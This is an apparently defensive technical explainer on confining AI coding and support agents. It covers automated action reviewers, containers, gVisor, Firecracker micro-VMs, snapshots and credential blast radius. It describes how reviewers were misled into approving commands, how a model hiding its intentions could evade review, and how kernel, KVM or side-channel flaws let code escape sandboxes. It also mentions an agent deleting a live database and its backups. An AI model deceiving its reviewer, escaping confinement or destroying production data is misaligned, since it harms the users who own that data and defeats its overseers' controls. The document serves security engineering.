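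One argument against relying on a model to review actions is that missing one dangerous action in nine may be acceptable for scratch files but not for the only copy of a customer database. Another is that a model may misjudge the same kind of request for every customer who uses it, whereas tired people miss different things on different days.

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI acknowledge that people and automated attackers misled Auto-review into approving some commands, and they don't expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees. They also warn that it can't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check its actions.

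Both arguments can be right, because they compare the automated reviewer with different alternatives. For routine coding, the alternative is usually a person clicking through prompts or no check at all, and the automated reviewer is better than either. For an irreversible production change, a company can improve on habitual clicking, for example by assigning a named engineer who gets few requests and has enough time to check them. The engineer can also find out things the automated reviewer may not know, such as whether last night's backup worked or whether a colleague still needs the old database.

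Anthropic's advice follows this division. In March it said auto mode was not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". In August it reported that the reviewer had matched or beaten manual approval on every measure, but still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, says that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review on sensitive operations.

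Requiring an approval prompt for such operations isn't enough by itself. Yan's participants approved nearly half of the overreaching actions that a model had correctly referred to them. Hossain and colleagues suggest dividing the work differently, with a monitor that is ordinary software. It records where each file's contents came from and compares a proposed action with the user's original restrictions. When the monitor blocked every action it judged a violation or could not assess, unauthorised effects in one agent's 120 attack runs fell from 52 to six, and completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100 of 120.

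They propose that such a monitor should block clear violations itself and send a person only the cases it can't settle, stating what evidence is missing. For the support agent, that could mean telling an engineer that the harness cannot confirm a recent backup of the customer table, instead of asking whether to run a deletion command. The engineer then has a specific fact to check before answering. This approach depends on a complete record of what the agent did. When the researchers removed part of that record, the monitor caught only 64% of the violations that built up over several steps, and blocking every uncertain case reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to 77%.

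## How containers and gVisor confine code

A person can check a backup before approving a deletion, but nobody can usefully check every script the support agent writes while trying to reproduce a bug, because a script may be hundreds of lines long and install packages written by strangers. A company can skip approval for these scripts if it runs them in a sandbox, where they can do little damage.

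The word "sandbox" covers very different products. Three questions describe any of them:

- **What enforces the boundary?** It may be the host machine's kernel, a second kernel or the processor. If code inside the sandbox can tamper with whatever enforces the boundary, the boundary fails.
- **What may cross it?** A sandbox with no files or network access would be very safe, but most agents could do no work in it.
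- **How long does the environment last?** Damage to a temporary environment disappears when the environment does.

When Claude runs code in the claude.ai chat service, the code runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and the files are kept only for that session. Claude Code's sandbox runs on the user's computer, and changes to the project folder are permanent. A script that deletes everything it can reach would destroy very little of value in claude.ai, but perhaps a week's work in Claude Code.

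### The parts of a Linux container

A container is a group of ordinary Linux processes to which the kernel applies extra rules. Four mechanisms do most of the work.

Namespaces restrict what a process can see. The kernel gives the container its own process list, file tree and network devices. A script that lists running programs finds only those in its container. A process can appear to be the administrator inside the container while having very few rights outside it.

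Control groups restrict how much a process can use, including memory and processor time. They stop a runaway script from taking the whole machine.

Capabilities divide the administrator's powers into separate permissions, such as changing network settings or ignoring file permissions. A container can run a program as administrator while withholding most of these. These capabilities differ from the ones Hardy recommended for the confused deputy problem, which each refer to a particular object.

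System-call filters restrict which requests a process can make to the kernel. On Linux, the usual mechanism is seccomp. Docker, a container program, has to suit almost any software, so its default filter is loose. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, confirmed an earlier finding that the filter blocks only about 44 calls, and counted 361 that it always allows. A company could write a much tighter filter for a program it knew well, but it doesn't know in advance which calls an agent's scripts will need.

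These protections also depend on the settings. Daytona, the only plain-container product that Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested, started its containers in a "privileged" mode that turns off Docker's default filter.

*Rootfs Overlay* (Ranjan, 2023) explains that a container starts from a read-only image and stores its changes in a separate layer, which disappears with the container. But an administrator can connect a folder from the host, and changes to that folder remain after the container is gone. If an administrator connects the company's real source code to the support agent's container this way, discarding the container will not undo a bad edit.

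### Why one kernel flaw can defeat all four

All four mechanisms are part of the host kernel, and code in the container makes its system calls to that same kernel. The kernel records each process's namespaces, limits and permissions in its own memory. If a flaw lets a process alter that memory, the process can change those records or gain the kernel's own privileges, without defeating each mechanism separately. Podala Narasimha therefore treats a single kernel vulnerability as enough for code to escape a container.

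Filters still help, because a process cannot use a flaw that it can reach only through a blocked call, but they do not protect against flaws in the calls they permit. gVisor's *Introduction to gVisor security* describes code in such a sandbox as "only one system call away from host compromise". gVisor's developers are promoting an alternative, but developers of shared-kernel sandboxes also acknowledge this risk. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) present a shared-kernel sandbox for AI agents and explicitly exclude kernel vulnerabilities from what it protects against.

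A container escape matters most on a shared machine. If a cloud provider runs many customers' agents on one host, code that escapes one customer's container may reach all the others.

### Sandboxes on a developer's computer

A coding agent may run dozens of short commands a minute on its user's computer. Wang and Zheng report that a Docker container takes roughly 300 milliseconds to start, a delay the user would notice if every command needed a new container. Coding agents therefore often use the operating system's restrictions directly.

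Claude Code confines commands with Seatbelt, which is built into macOS, or bubblewrap, a Linux tool that sets up namespaces around a command. The restrictions also apply to every program the command starts. Commands can change files only in the project folder, but according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, they can by default read almost the entire computer unless the user denies access to particular folders. A manipulated agent could therefore read a login key that the user forgot to protect. The network restrictions would then have to stop the agent from sending the key out, which is one reason Anthropic considers file and network limits ineffective without each other.

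Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. The built-in tools for reading and editing files rely on permission rules instead, and when Claude controls the screen, it uses the real desktop.

If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands outside the sandbox. The agent can also ask to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox, subject to the usual permission checks. Administrators can turn off both behaviours, and should if their company relies on the sandbox in place of approval.

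Landlock is a Linux feature that lets a program without administrator rights restrict its own access to files and network ports. Wang and Zheng's Sandlock combines it with system-call filters. The kernel enforces rules known in advance, such as which folders a command may change. A supervisor process outside the sandbox handles the rest, such as whether to allow an internet address. Sandlock can also hold back a command's file changes until the user chooses to keep or discard them, which makes many destructive edits reversible. Sandlock adds about five milliseconds to the start of each command.

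All these tools share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw can defeat them. They are still well worth using on a laptop because they can help stop a manipulated agent from deleting a folder or uploading a password, neither of which requires a kernel flaw. They also add little enough overhead to leave on all the time.

### gVisor's second kernel

gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, puts a second kernel between the code and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program. Its developers rewrote a large part of Linux from scratch, including the handling of processes, memory, files and networks. They used the language Go, which prevents many of the memory errors that cause flaws in kernels written in C.

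A filter controls whether the host kernel carries out a system call, whereas the Sentry carries out the call itself. If a script requests its process number, the Sentry looks it up in a table it keeps for the sandbox and returns it. Some requests require help from the host. For example, when one process is waiting for data from another, the Sentry may make a host call to pause the waiting process. But the Sentry determines that call and its details, and the script's own call never passes through to the host.

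A separate program called the Gofer controls access to the container's files. It runs outside the sandbox with slightly more authority than the Sentry. Each container has its own Gofer, according to gVisor's *What is gVisor?*.

Networking was harder to add safely, and gVisor's developers (2020) warned that it could significantly weaken the security model. They therefore put a complete network stack, the code that tracks connections and divides data into packets, inside the Sentry. The Sentry exchanges finished packets with a virtual network device, so it does not need the host kernel to open connections.

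gVisor also has to intercept every system call before the host kernel acts on it. There are two supported ways to do this.

Systrap has been gVisor's default since mid-2023. *Releasing Systrap* (Bogomolov, 2023) describes how it works. gVisor installs a strict filter on the sandboxed program, so when the program makes a system call, the host kernel sends it a signal instead of carrying out the call. A small piece of gVisor code receives the signal, writes the request into memory shared with the Sentry, and waits for the answer. On x86 processors, gVisor can then replace the instructions that made the call with a direct jump to its own code, so later calls from that point skip both the filter and the signal.

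The other method uses KVM, the part of Linux that supports virtual machines. It separates the program from the Sentry with the processor's virtualization features, but doesn't start a second copy of Linux or imitate hardware. gVisor's *Platform Guide* recommends KVM on physical machines and Systrap inside virtual machines, which is where most cloud customers run their software.

### How a script opens a file

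Suppose the support agent's script opens a customer's log file in a folder that the company has connected from the host. In a plain container:

1. The script makes a system call containing the file's path, and the host kernel receives it.
2. The kernel applies the container's filter, which allows programs to open files because nearly all of them have to.
3. The kernel finds the path in the container's own file tree and checks the permissions.
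4. The kernel opens the file and returns a file descriptor, a number that the script uses to refer to the open file.

Under gVisor's default settings, the same request takes a longer route:

1. The script makes the same system call. Systrap intercepts it and sends the request to the Sentry.
2. The Sentry finds the path in its own file tree and checks the permissions.
3. The Sentry already has a descriptor for the connected folder, which it obtained from the Gofer. It makes its own host call to open the log file within that folder.
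4. The host kernel applies the Sentry's filter, which allows this call only in a form that won't follow a link to somewhere else. It then returns a descriptor to the Sentry.
5. The Sentry keeps that descriptor and gives the script a number of its own.

The script can read the log with or without gVisor, since the company gave it access. Under gVisor, however, the host kernel never handles a call that the script composed. To attack the host kernel through its system calls, the script would first have to take control of the Sentry.

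The third step used to be stricter. Ranjan (2023) explains in *Faster filesystem access with Directfs* that the Sentry originally could not open host files, so the Gofer opened each one for it. Letting the Sentry open files directly cut the running time of a set of real workloads by 12%, but gVisor now depends less on the Sentry's filter and more on Linux's file isolation. Administrators can still choose the older arrangement.

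### What gVisor leaves to the host

gVisor's *Security Model* limits the sandbox to communicating with the Gofer, exchanging packets with the virtual network device, and making a small set of host system calls. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the Sentry's filter allowed 84 calls, compared with the 361 that Docker's default filter always allows. In their tests the Sentry used between 33 and 41 different calls, while the plain container used between 57 and 62. Those last figures make the two look more alike than they are, because code in a container chooses its own host calls and code under gVisor does not.

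A full escape through system calls would normally require one flaw in the Sentry and another in the host kernel. The two share no code, so the same mistake is unlikely to appear in both. This makes gVisor's isolation much stronger than a plain container's, although the comparison doesn't account for how often people find flaws in the Sentry or the host kernel.

gVisor relies on the host's control groups to stop a script from using up memory or processor time. It also doesn't protect the software that starts containers. An attacker who controls that software could simply start one without gVisor.

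gVisor also doesn't generally stop side-channel attacks, in which code infers secrets from effects such as how long an operation takes. The sandboxed program still runs directly on the host's processor. Sandboxes that use the same files can also share host memory, according to gVisor's *Resource Model*. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) examines timing leaks through such shared files in gVisor, containers and virtual machines.

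gVisor's most important limit for agents is that it doesn't restrict how code uses the access the company has given the sandbox. If the support agent's sandbox contains the customer database password and can connect to the database, a script can delete the customer table without attacking any kernel, and gVisor would carry out every system call correctly.

### What gVisor costs

Young, Zhu and colleagues (2019) compared gVisor with Docker's ordinary containers in *The True Cost of Containing*. gVisor was slower in nearly every test, but the size of the slowdown varied widely.

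| Task, measured in 2019 | Time under gVisor, compared with a plain container |
|---|---|
| Simple system call | 2.2 times |
| Downloading a large file | 2.8 times |
| Reading small files | 11 times |
| Opening and closing a file stored inside the Sentry | 12 times |
| Opening and closing a file on the host | 216 times |

Young and colleagues also built three versions of one system call to find out what slowed gVisor down. The call took 0.29 microseconds in a plain container. Under gVisor, it took 0.63 microseconds if the Sentry answered alone, 5.96 if the Sentry made a host call, and 45.5 if it needed the Gofer. Most of the added time came from crossing between programs, and opening a host file involved several crossings.

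Ordinary calculation involves no system calls. gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports that gVisor does not slow processor instructions, or reads and writes to memory a program already has, because the program runs directly on the processor. Most of the guide's charts use an older method of intercepting system calls that gVisor no longer supports, so they exaggerate the current delay for those calls.

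A program's slowdown therefore depends mainly on how often it makes system calls. If it takes *T* seconds without gVisor and makes *k* calls, and gVisor adds *d* seconds to each, then

*overhead = k × d / T*

gVisor (2021) published measurements from the payments company Ant. A very simple system call took 62 nanoseconds on ordinary Linux and 830 under gVisor with KVM, so *d*, the added time per call, is 768 nanoseconds. A program that makes 10,000 such calls a second would slow down by about 0.8%, and one that makes a million would slow down by about 77%, or more if many of its calls needed the host. Ant found that 70% of its applications slowed down by less than 1%.

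Other designs that hand each call to a separate program have the same problem. *SysComb* (2026) measured several general methods, though not gVisor, at 2,658 to 12,019 nanoseconds per call.

This formula explains which jobs slow down most. Bogomolov contrasts video conversion, which is mostly calculation, with compiling software, which opens and writes thousands of files. The Redis database is a harder case still, because it does very little work between network requests. The support agent's work is probably closer to compiling, since the agent installs packages and runs tests.

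gVisor's developers have since made file operations much cheaper. One change keeps a container's temporary files inside the sandbox, so the Sentry can usually handle them without contacting the Gofer. Ranjan reports that this cut a test designed to stress the file system from 263 seconds to 3. A real build improved far less, but its overhead still halved.

*Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a deployment of healthcare agents, reports that gVisor added roughly 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and 20–40% to sequential file reads. The agents waited about 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each model response, so their users would hardly notice the added delay. They would notice it if a script opened thousands of connections between model responses.

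Programs can also fail in gVisor if they need a Linux feature that the Sentry lacks or handles differently. The largest published test of gVisor's compatibility comes from the Chinese technology company Tencent, which runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train coding agents. In April 2026, its engineers reported on gVisor's blog that they had run 74,379 programming test cases in both plain containers and gVisor. The pass rate was 86.78% in plain containers and 85.18% in gVisor, which rose to 86.91% after they fixed the problems they found. These results suggest that incompatibility is now rare in this kind of work, at least for a company with engineers who can fix the remaining faults. The final difference of 0.13 percentage points is too small to show that gVisor is better than plain containers.

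Some of those faults were hard to spot. In one, a common terminal program kept a processor core 96.6% busy under gVisor while doing nothing useful. Others were timing bugs in the tested software, which slower system calls made more likely to appear. A company that moves its agents to gVisor should therefore run the same jobs in a plain container first, so it doesn't blame the sandbox for tests that were already failing.

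### gVisor in use for agents

Anthropic chose gVisor for claude.ai because the code runs on Anthropic's servers. The company has to protect its own systems and keep its customers apart, and a shared kernel would be a weak barrier. Before the launch, Anthropic focused its security review on the newer parts it had built around gVisor, because gVisor and seccomp had already withstood years of attention from capable attackers. Anthropic reports that gVisor, seccomp and its virtual machine software have all been dependable, and that the part that failed was a network proxy it had written itself. One company's experience doesn't show that gVisor has no serious flaws, but it is a good reason to prefer widely tested isolation software to a home-made substitute, and to examine the connections around it most carefully.

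Companies that run their own agents can set up something similar with Agent Sandbox, an open-source project for Kubernetes. A developer requests a sandbox through a standard interface, and the administrator chooses the isolation technology behind it. The project supports gVisor and Kata Containers. Kata Containers runs each group of containers in a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

Agent Sandbox can also keep a pool of sandboxes ready so that an agent doesn't have to wait for one to start. Podala Narasimha considers this important because it makes a separate sandbox for every session practical. If the support agent used one sandbox for all its customers, a file planted during one customer's bug report could still be there when the agent opened the next report. Podala Narasimha's example configuration also leaves out the token that would let code in the sandbox send commands to the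 cluster, since a generated script doesn't need it.

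## How Firecracker and other micro-VMs confine code

gVisor answers a script's system calls with a program that imitates Linux. A virtual machine answers them with Linux itself. It runs its own copy of the kernel, and the processor keeps that copy apart from the host's. Traditional virtual machines start too slowly and use too much memory for a company to create one for every short job. Amazon Web Services (AWS) therefore built Firecracker, an open-source program that creates micro-VMs, which are virtual machines with very few virtual devices and a fast start.

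### Hardware virtualization

Modern processors have a separate mode for running the software inside a virtual machine, which is called the guest. Guest code runs directly on the processor at close to full speed, but it can use only the memory the host has assigned it. This limit applies even to the guest's kernel, which otherwise has complete control inside the virtual machine. When the guest needs something from outside, such as data from a disk, the processor stops running it and returns control to the host.

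KVM, a part of the Linux kernel that gVisor can also use, manages this mode. Weissman, Eisenbarth and colleagues explain in *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM* that KVM gives other programs a common way to use the virtualization features of Intel and AMD processors. The virtual machine monitor is one of these programs and runs on the host like any other application. It sets up the guest's memory, starts the guest, and imitates the devices the guest needs.

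*Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) explains why AWS wanted this kind of isolation for Lambda, its service for running customers' code. A container's system-call filter has to allow enough calls for all the customers' programs to run. A trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, but a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224. Code in a virtual machine can use every call that Linux offers, because the calls go to the guest's kernel, which the host treats as untrusted.

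### Firecracker's design

The usual monitor for KVM was QEMU, which can emulate more than 40 devices and has over 1.4 million lines of code. A flaw in any device that a guest can reach might let the guest escape. AWS kept KVM but replaced QEMU with Firecracker, which has about 50,000 lines of code and is written in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Each micro-VM gets its own Firecracker process.

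Firecracker's 2020 design had only a disk, a network card, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller. It had no USB, video or sound and could not start Windows. As of January 2026, the project page also lists a source of random numbers and vsock, a direct channel between guest and host that needs no network.

Firecracker gives the guest a simple virtual disk made of numbered blocks, which the guest's kernel organises into files. AWS chose this over letting the guest open files in a host folder because file systems are large and complex, and sharing one would have exposed much more of the host kernel to the guest.

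Firecracker also limits how fast a guest can use its disk and network. Each limit uses a token bucket, which refills at a fixed rate and loses one token per operation. If the bucket holds *b* tokens and gains *r* tokens a second, the guest can perform at most *b + rt* operations in any *t* seconds, apart from a one-time allowance for starting up. A second bucket can limit the amount of data transferred. These limits stop a runaway script from slowing other customers' machines, and code inside the guest cannot switch them off because Firecracker applies them from outside.

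A program called the jailer confines Firecracker itself before the guest starts. It uses the container mechanisms described earlier, including namespaces and a system-call filter, and leaves Firecracker with access to little more than its own program file and the micro-VM's disk. In 2020 the filter allowed 24 system calls and restricted their arguments. USENIX's *Musings* (2020) gave 68 as the equivalent number for gVisor.

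### The same file, opened in a micro-VM

In the gVisor example, the support agent's script opened a customer's log in a folder connected from the host. Firecracker's 2020 design cannot connect a host folder, so the harness first has to copy the log onto the virtual disk. The script can then open it:

1. The script makes a system call, and the guest's kernel receives it. Neither Firecracker nor the host kernel is involved.
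2. The guest's kernel looks up the path and checks the permissions. If the relevant parts of the disk are already in its memory, it opens the file and returns a file descriptor.
3. Otherwise, it writes a request for certain disk blocks into its memory, where Firecracker can read it, and signals the virtual disk.
4. KVM passes the signal to Firecracker, which checks the rate limit and reads the blocks from a file on the host. The jailer's filter applies to the system calls that Firecracker makes.
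5. Firecracker puts the data into the guest's memory and notifies the guest's kernel, which finishes opening the log.

The request that leaves the guest contains block numbers but no file path. This protects the host kernel, which never has to interpret a file name chosen by the script. It also means security software on the host cannot easily tell which file the script opened.

### What must fail before code reaches the host

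A script that takes over the guest's kernel controls everything in the micro-VM. Firecracker's designers assumed this could happen. To reach the host, the script must still exploit a flaw in the monitor, KVM or the processor.

A flaw in one of the virtual devices could give the script control of the Firecracker process. The jailer still confines that process, so to escape, the script would also need a flaw in the host kernel that it can reach through the few permitted system calls, or a mistake in how the company set up the jailer.

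A flaw in KVM is more serious because KVM runs inside the host kernel, where the jailer has no effect. One such flaw could be enough for a full escape. KVM had about 120,000 lines of code in 2020, far fewer than the whole of Linux but more than Firecracker.

Processor flaws mostly leak data through side-channel attacks of the kind gVisor does not generally stop. Agache and colleagues write that no single layer can stop all these attacks. For its own services, AWS turns off the feature that lets two programs share a processor core at the same time, and it avoids sharing files or identical memory pages between guests. Other companies that run Firecracker must make these changes themselves. Weissman and colleagues also note that Firecracker runs its virtual devices in the same process as the guest, where some Spectre attacks can work. They consider this less of a threat because each guest has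 its own copy of those devices.

AWS also needs to fix newly found flaws quickly. It replaces each host's entire software image instead of updating programs one at a time, then checks that every host has the new version.

The number of permitted system calls is only a rough measure of exposure, because one call can run much more kernel code than another. In *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020) measured which host kernel code ran under Linux containers, gVisor and Firecracker. Both gVisor and Firecracker ran substantially more host kernel code than ordinary Linux programs did, even though both move work out of the host kernel. Agache and colleagues cite an earlier study in which virtualization used fewer host kernel functions than running programs directly, so the result may depend on the set-up and on what researchers count.

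The finding of Anjali and colleagues is a good reason not to assume that a micro-VM uses little of the host kernel. It doesn't show that micro-VMs are easier to escape from than containers, because the code inside a micro-VM, like code inside gVisor, doesn't choose the calls that reach the host. Monitors also rely mostly on frequently used kernel code, where research cited by Agache and colleagues found only 3% of kernel bugs.

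### Start time and memory

Firecracker's best-known figures, both from AWS, are a start time of 125 milliseconds and memory overhead of less than 5 MB. Both are narrower measurements than a reader might expect.

The 125 milliseconds run from when Firecracker receives the command to start a micro-VM until the guest begins its first program, according to the project's specification as quoted in a programmer's blog post, also titled *Firecracker* (2021). This excludes the time needed to launch and configure Firecracker, prepare the disk, and start the user's software. AWS's *Announcing the Firecracker Open Source Technology* gives the figure for one type of physical server and the default micro-VM size.

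Agache and colleagues tested micro-VMs with one processor, 256 MB of memory, a minimal kernel and no network card. When 50 started at once, 99% of the pre-configured ones were ready within 146 milliseconds. Adding a network card took about 20 milliseconds more, and using Ubuntu's standard kernel added about 900. They also report a start time of "as little as 150ms" with a realistic set of guest software.

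Excluding memory used by the guest's kernel, the monitor's memory overhead was about 3 MB for Firecracker and 131 MB for QEMU. For a small Lambda function with 128 MB, Firecracker adds about 2%, while QEMU would double the memory needed.

Outside measurements of complete start times are much longer. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) timed everything needed to start a container and found 0.57 seconds for Docker, 0.68 for gVisor, 1.9 for Kata Containers and 2.4 for Firecracker. The paper presents a competing product, but it fairly attributes the difference to AWS timing only the machine's start. *Are Unikernels Ready for Serverless on the Edge?* (2024) timed a small program from the first request to its answer. A plain container was slightly faster than a Linux micro-VM, and gVisor was slowest at about 656 milliseconds. The two papers rank gVisor and micro-VMs in opposite orders, so the surrounding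 software probably matters at least as much as the isolation method, and a company should time its own complete set-up.

A running micro-VM handles most system calls with little overhead because they stay inside the guest. Disk and network traffic add more overhead. In the 2020 tests, Firecracker managed about 13,000 small disk reads a second on hardware capable of 340,000, and about 15 gigabits of network traffic a second, compared with 44 on the host. Agache and colleagues expected to improve the disk figure, so it may now be out of date.

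| | Container | gVisor | Firecracker micro-VM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the host's kernel? | Yes | Partly: a second kernel answers the code but relies on the host's | No: it has its own Linux kernel, although KVM and the monitor use the host's |
| What code can attack first | The host kernel, through at least 361 calls under Docker's default filter | gVisor's kernel, which can make 84 kinds of host call | Virtual devices, KVM and the processor; the monitor could make 24 kinds of host call in 2020 |
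| Complete start, measured in 2025 | 0.57 seconds | 0.68 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| Main overhead | Very little | Slower system calls, especially for opening files | Memory for a second kernel, slower disk and network |
| Compatibility | Nearly all Linux software | Most Linux software, with occasional faults | Nearly all Linux software, unless it needs special hardware |

For the support agent's scripts, gVisor is easier to add to existing containers and does not need hardware virtualization on the host. A micro-VM is better if the scripts need unusual Linux features or make very many system calls, or if the company doesn't want to depend on gVisor's re-creation of Linux.

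### What snapshots save and duplicate

A support agent that waits two seconds for each new sandbox would be tolerable, but a busy service needs something faster. One method is to keep some micro-VMs running in reserve. Agache and colleagues calculate the average number needed as

*reserve = new sandboxes per second × seconds to create one*

At eight new sandboxes a second and 125 milliseconds each, one spare is enough. At 2.4 seconds each, the company would need about 19.

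The other method is a snapshot, a saved copy of a running micro-VM. AWS uses snapshots in Lambda MicroVMs, a service it launched in June 2026 for code written by users or AI. According to AWS's *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control*, a developer supplies the software, and AWS starts it once and saves a snapshot. Each new micro-VM resumes from that snapshot with the software already running. AWS can also suspend an idle micro-VM and resume it later, up to a total running time of eight hours. An older copy of Firecracker's snapshot documentation gives a target of under 8 milliseconds for resuming a small micro-VM on an Intel processor.

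According to AWS's *Working with snapshots*, a snapshot contains the disk, the memory of every running process, and any open files and network connections. The connections may no longer work after a restart, and programs then have to reopen them. More seriously, every micro-VM started from the same snapshot begins with the same values, including ones that are supposed to be unique.

If the support agent's software creates a secret key as it starts, and the company takes a snapshot a second later, every sandbox started from that snapshot will have the same key. Anyone who learns the key in one customer's sandbox then knows it for all of them. Random numbers can repeat too, because a program usually computes them from a hidden starting value, which the snapshot also copies. Two sandboxes with the same starting value can produce the same passwords or encryption keys.

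Firecracker can warn a guest that it has been copied or restored. UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID* specifies a 128-bit random identifier that changes each time this happens. When the Linux kernel detects a change, it gives its random number generator a new starting value. However, Chalios (2022) points out in *#snapsafe* that this doesn't change other programs' generators or existing identifiers. AWS's *#SNAPSAFETY* (2024) adds that the warning is "slightly racy", meaning a program may ask for random numbers before the kernel has responded to it.

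AWS therefore advises developers to create keys and identifiers after a micro-VM starts, and to use random number generators that draw on the kernel's. It also supplies a modified version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A snapshot also writes any secrets in memory to storage. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) proposes a way for programs to mark sensitive memory so that the system erases it when the machine is suspended.

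If a company takes a snapshot of a sandbox after the agent has read a malicious bug report, every sandbox started from it may contain the malicious text or files the agent created because of it. The snapshot should come from a sandbox that has never handled outside material.

### Micro-VMs for agents

E2B and Vercel Sandbox, which rent out sandboxes for agents' code, both use Firecracker, according to Prasakis's *SideKernel* (2026). Lambda MicroVMs can also sandbox the code that Anthropic's hosted agents run. According to AWS's *Using Lambda MicroVMs as a sandbox for Claude Managed Agents*, Anthropic runs the model and the agent loop, while the agent's tool calls run in a micro-VM that the customer controls.

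Agent Sandbox offers Kata Containers as a virtual-machine alternative to gVisor. Kata lets companies keep their existing container images and Kubernetes tools. It works with several virtual machine monitors, and AWS announced that version 1.5 added support for Firecracker.

Firecracker needs Linux and KVM, so it does not run directly on Windows or macOS. Docker Sandboxes, released in January 2026, runs coding agents in micro-VMs on the user's computer. According to one developer's notes on *Firecracker*, Docker wrote its own monitor to support several operating systems.

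*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source system that runs each job in a Firecracker micro-VM with no network card. Commands, outside connections and finished work can pass only through vsock channels controlled by a program on the host, which submits each one to a separate signing service for approval and recording. The agent works on a copy of the project and returns its changes as a patch, which the system checks file by file before applying it to the original. Because there is no shared folder, deleting everything in the sandbox leaves the original project intact.

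All 13 of Tracekit Box's end-to-end checks passed, but they test whether the system works as designed, not whether a determined attacker could escape. The first version runs Firecracker without the jailer. It keeps Firecracker's default system-call filter but lacks the jailer's restrictions, so a flaw in a virtual device would be more dangerous. The log omits most of what happens inside the micro-VM. If an agent runs a script that starts 50 other programs, the log contains only the first command and anything that later crosses the boundary.

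As with gVisor, a micro-VM separates the support agent's customers from one another only if each session gets its own. Ordinary Lambda functions instead reuse one micro-VM for many requests to the same function, for up to 12 hours according to the 2020 paper.

### Claude Cowork's virtual machine

Claude Cowork, the desktop agent for office workers, uses a full virtual machine instead of a micro-VM, through the virtualization software built into macOS and Windows. The machine has its own Linux kernel, and the only parts of the computer visible inside it are a folder the user chooses and Claude's settings folder.

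Anthropic wanted a boundary that did not depend on these users' approval. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it, and planted text or a careless approval can cause that process to make an exception. Cowork originally ran the whole agent loop inside the virtual machine, so nothing outside it could grant an exception.

Cowork originally ran both its agent loop and the code it executed inside a virtual machine. If the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and Claude could not help the user fix the problem. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop onto the user's computer and left only code execution in the virtual machine. It considers the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still limits which files and network connections the code can use. That is reasonable for scripts, but the virtual machine would no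 longer contain a flaw in the software that runs the loop.

Anthropic also moved local connectors, the programs that link Claude to other software on the computer, out of the virtual machine. Some need to reach a local database or application, and virtual machine updates often broke others. A connector now has whatever access the user's computer gives it, so administrators have to decide which ones to trust.

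Isolation also made it harder for companies to monitor their staff's computers, because the security software that watches for suspicious programs and file changes cannot see inside Cowork's virtual machine. A script that searched the shared folder for passwords would appear only as activity by the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators export event logs, but it acknowledges that reading logs afterwards is not the same as live monitoring. A company that adopts virtual machines for agents should plan how to record activity inside them.

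### How many people use a sandbox

Prasakis surveyed 80 people in 2026, 68 of whom used AI coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38.2%) were using a sandbox, seven had stopped, and 35 had never used one.

Prasakis recruited people for the informal survey through professional contacts, a startup community in Zurich and online forums at Georgia Tech. About a third of the agent users worked in security, and Prasakis expects adoption among developers in general to be much lower. However, seven of the 35 who had never used a sandbox said that the one built into their coding agent was sufficient. If all seven had it switched on, the share would be 33 of 68, or 49%. The figures give some indication of adoption in one group of technical users, but they are not an estimate for the industry.

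Of the 33 current and former users, eight had trouble with networking tasks, such as opening a test website from outside the sandbox. Eight disliked having to set up their tools and logins again, and seven found it hard or slow to share files. Only four complained about speed. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulty.

Of the 35 people who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered it, 11 knew of no good option, and only four had looked into it and found it too difficult. Easier tools may help keep existing users, but turning on a sandbox by default would probably reach more new ones.

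Prasakis built SideKernel, a micro-VM sandbox for macOS, to remove the difficulties users reported. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19 of 23 tests of convenient features, while three other products each passed 12. Prasakis designed both SideKernel and the tests, so the score mainly shows that SideKernel has the features it was meant to have. Nobody has formally reviewed SideKernel's security.

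SideKernel automatically shares the user's current folder with the micro-VM, which saves the user from copying files in and out but also reduces protection. As Prasakis acknowledges, an agent can read, change or destroy anything in that folder without escaping from the micro-VM.

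## How files, network access and credentials set the blast radius

Any folder, password, network connection or email account that a user puts inside a micro-VM's boundary is exposed. For most companies, what they let into the sandbox probably matters more than the choice between gVisor and Firecracker.

### What an agent can reach

The blast radius is everything an agent's access would let it damage or disclose. It depends only on the set-up, so it stays the same whether or not anything goes wrong. The likelihood of harm is the chance that the agent will misuse some of that access, and the damage done is what it destroys or leaks on a particular occasion. At PocketOS, the agent's token could delete the live database and its backups. A better model might have made the deletion less likely, and Railway's recovery of the data greatly reduced the final loss, but the blast radius would have been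 the same without either because it depended on the token's permissions.

A confirmation gate doesn't shrink the blast radius, because the agent can still take a gated action if somebody approves it.

Indirect access also counts. Suppose the support agent's scripts can read a project folder, and a settings file in that folder contains the production database password. The customer table is then within reach, and so are the backups if the same database account manages them. To find the whole blast radius, a company can start with *R*₀, the things the agent can access directly, and keep adding whatever those things open:

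*R*ₙ₊₁ = *R*ₙ ∪ everything that the credentials and services in *R*ₙ give access to

The blast radius is the full set reached once another round adds nothing new. Analysts can easily stop at *R*₀ and miss most of it.

If a sandbox holds a production database password and can connect to the database, a script inside it can delete the customer table without attacking the sandbox. This is true with gVisor and even with a perfect micro-VM. The micro-VM still protects the host and the other sandboxes, but not the table, which the company cared about most.

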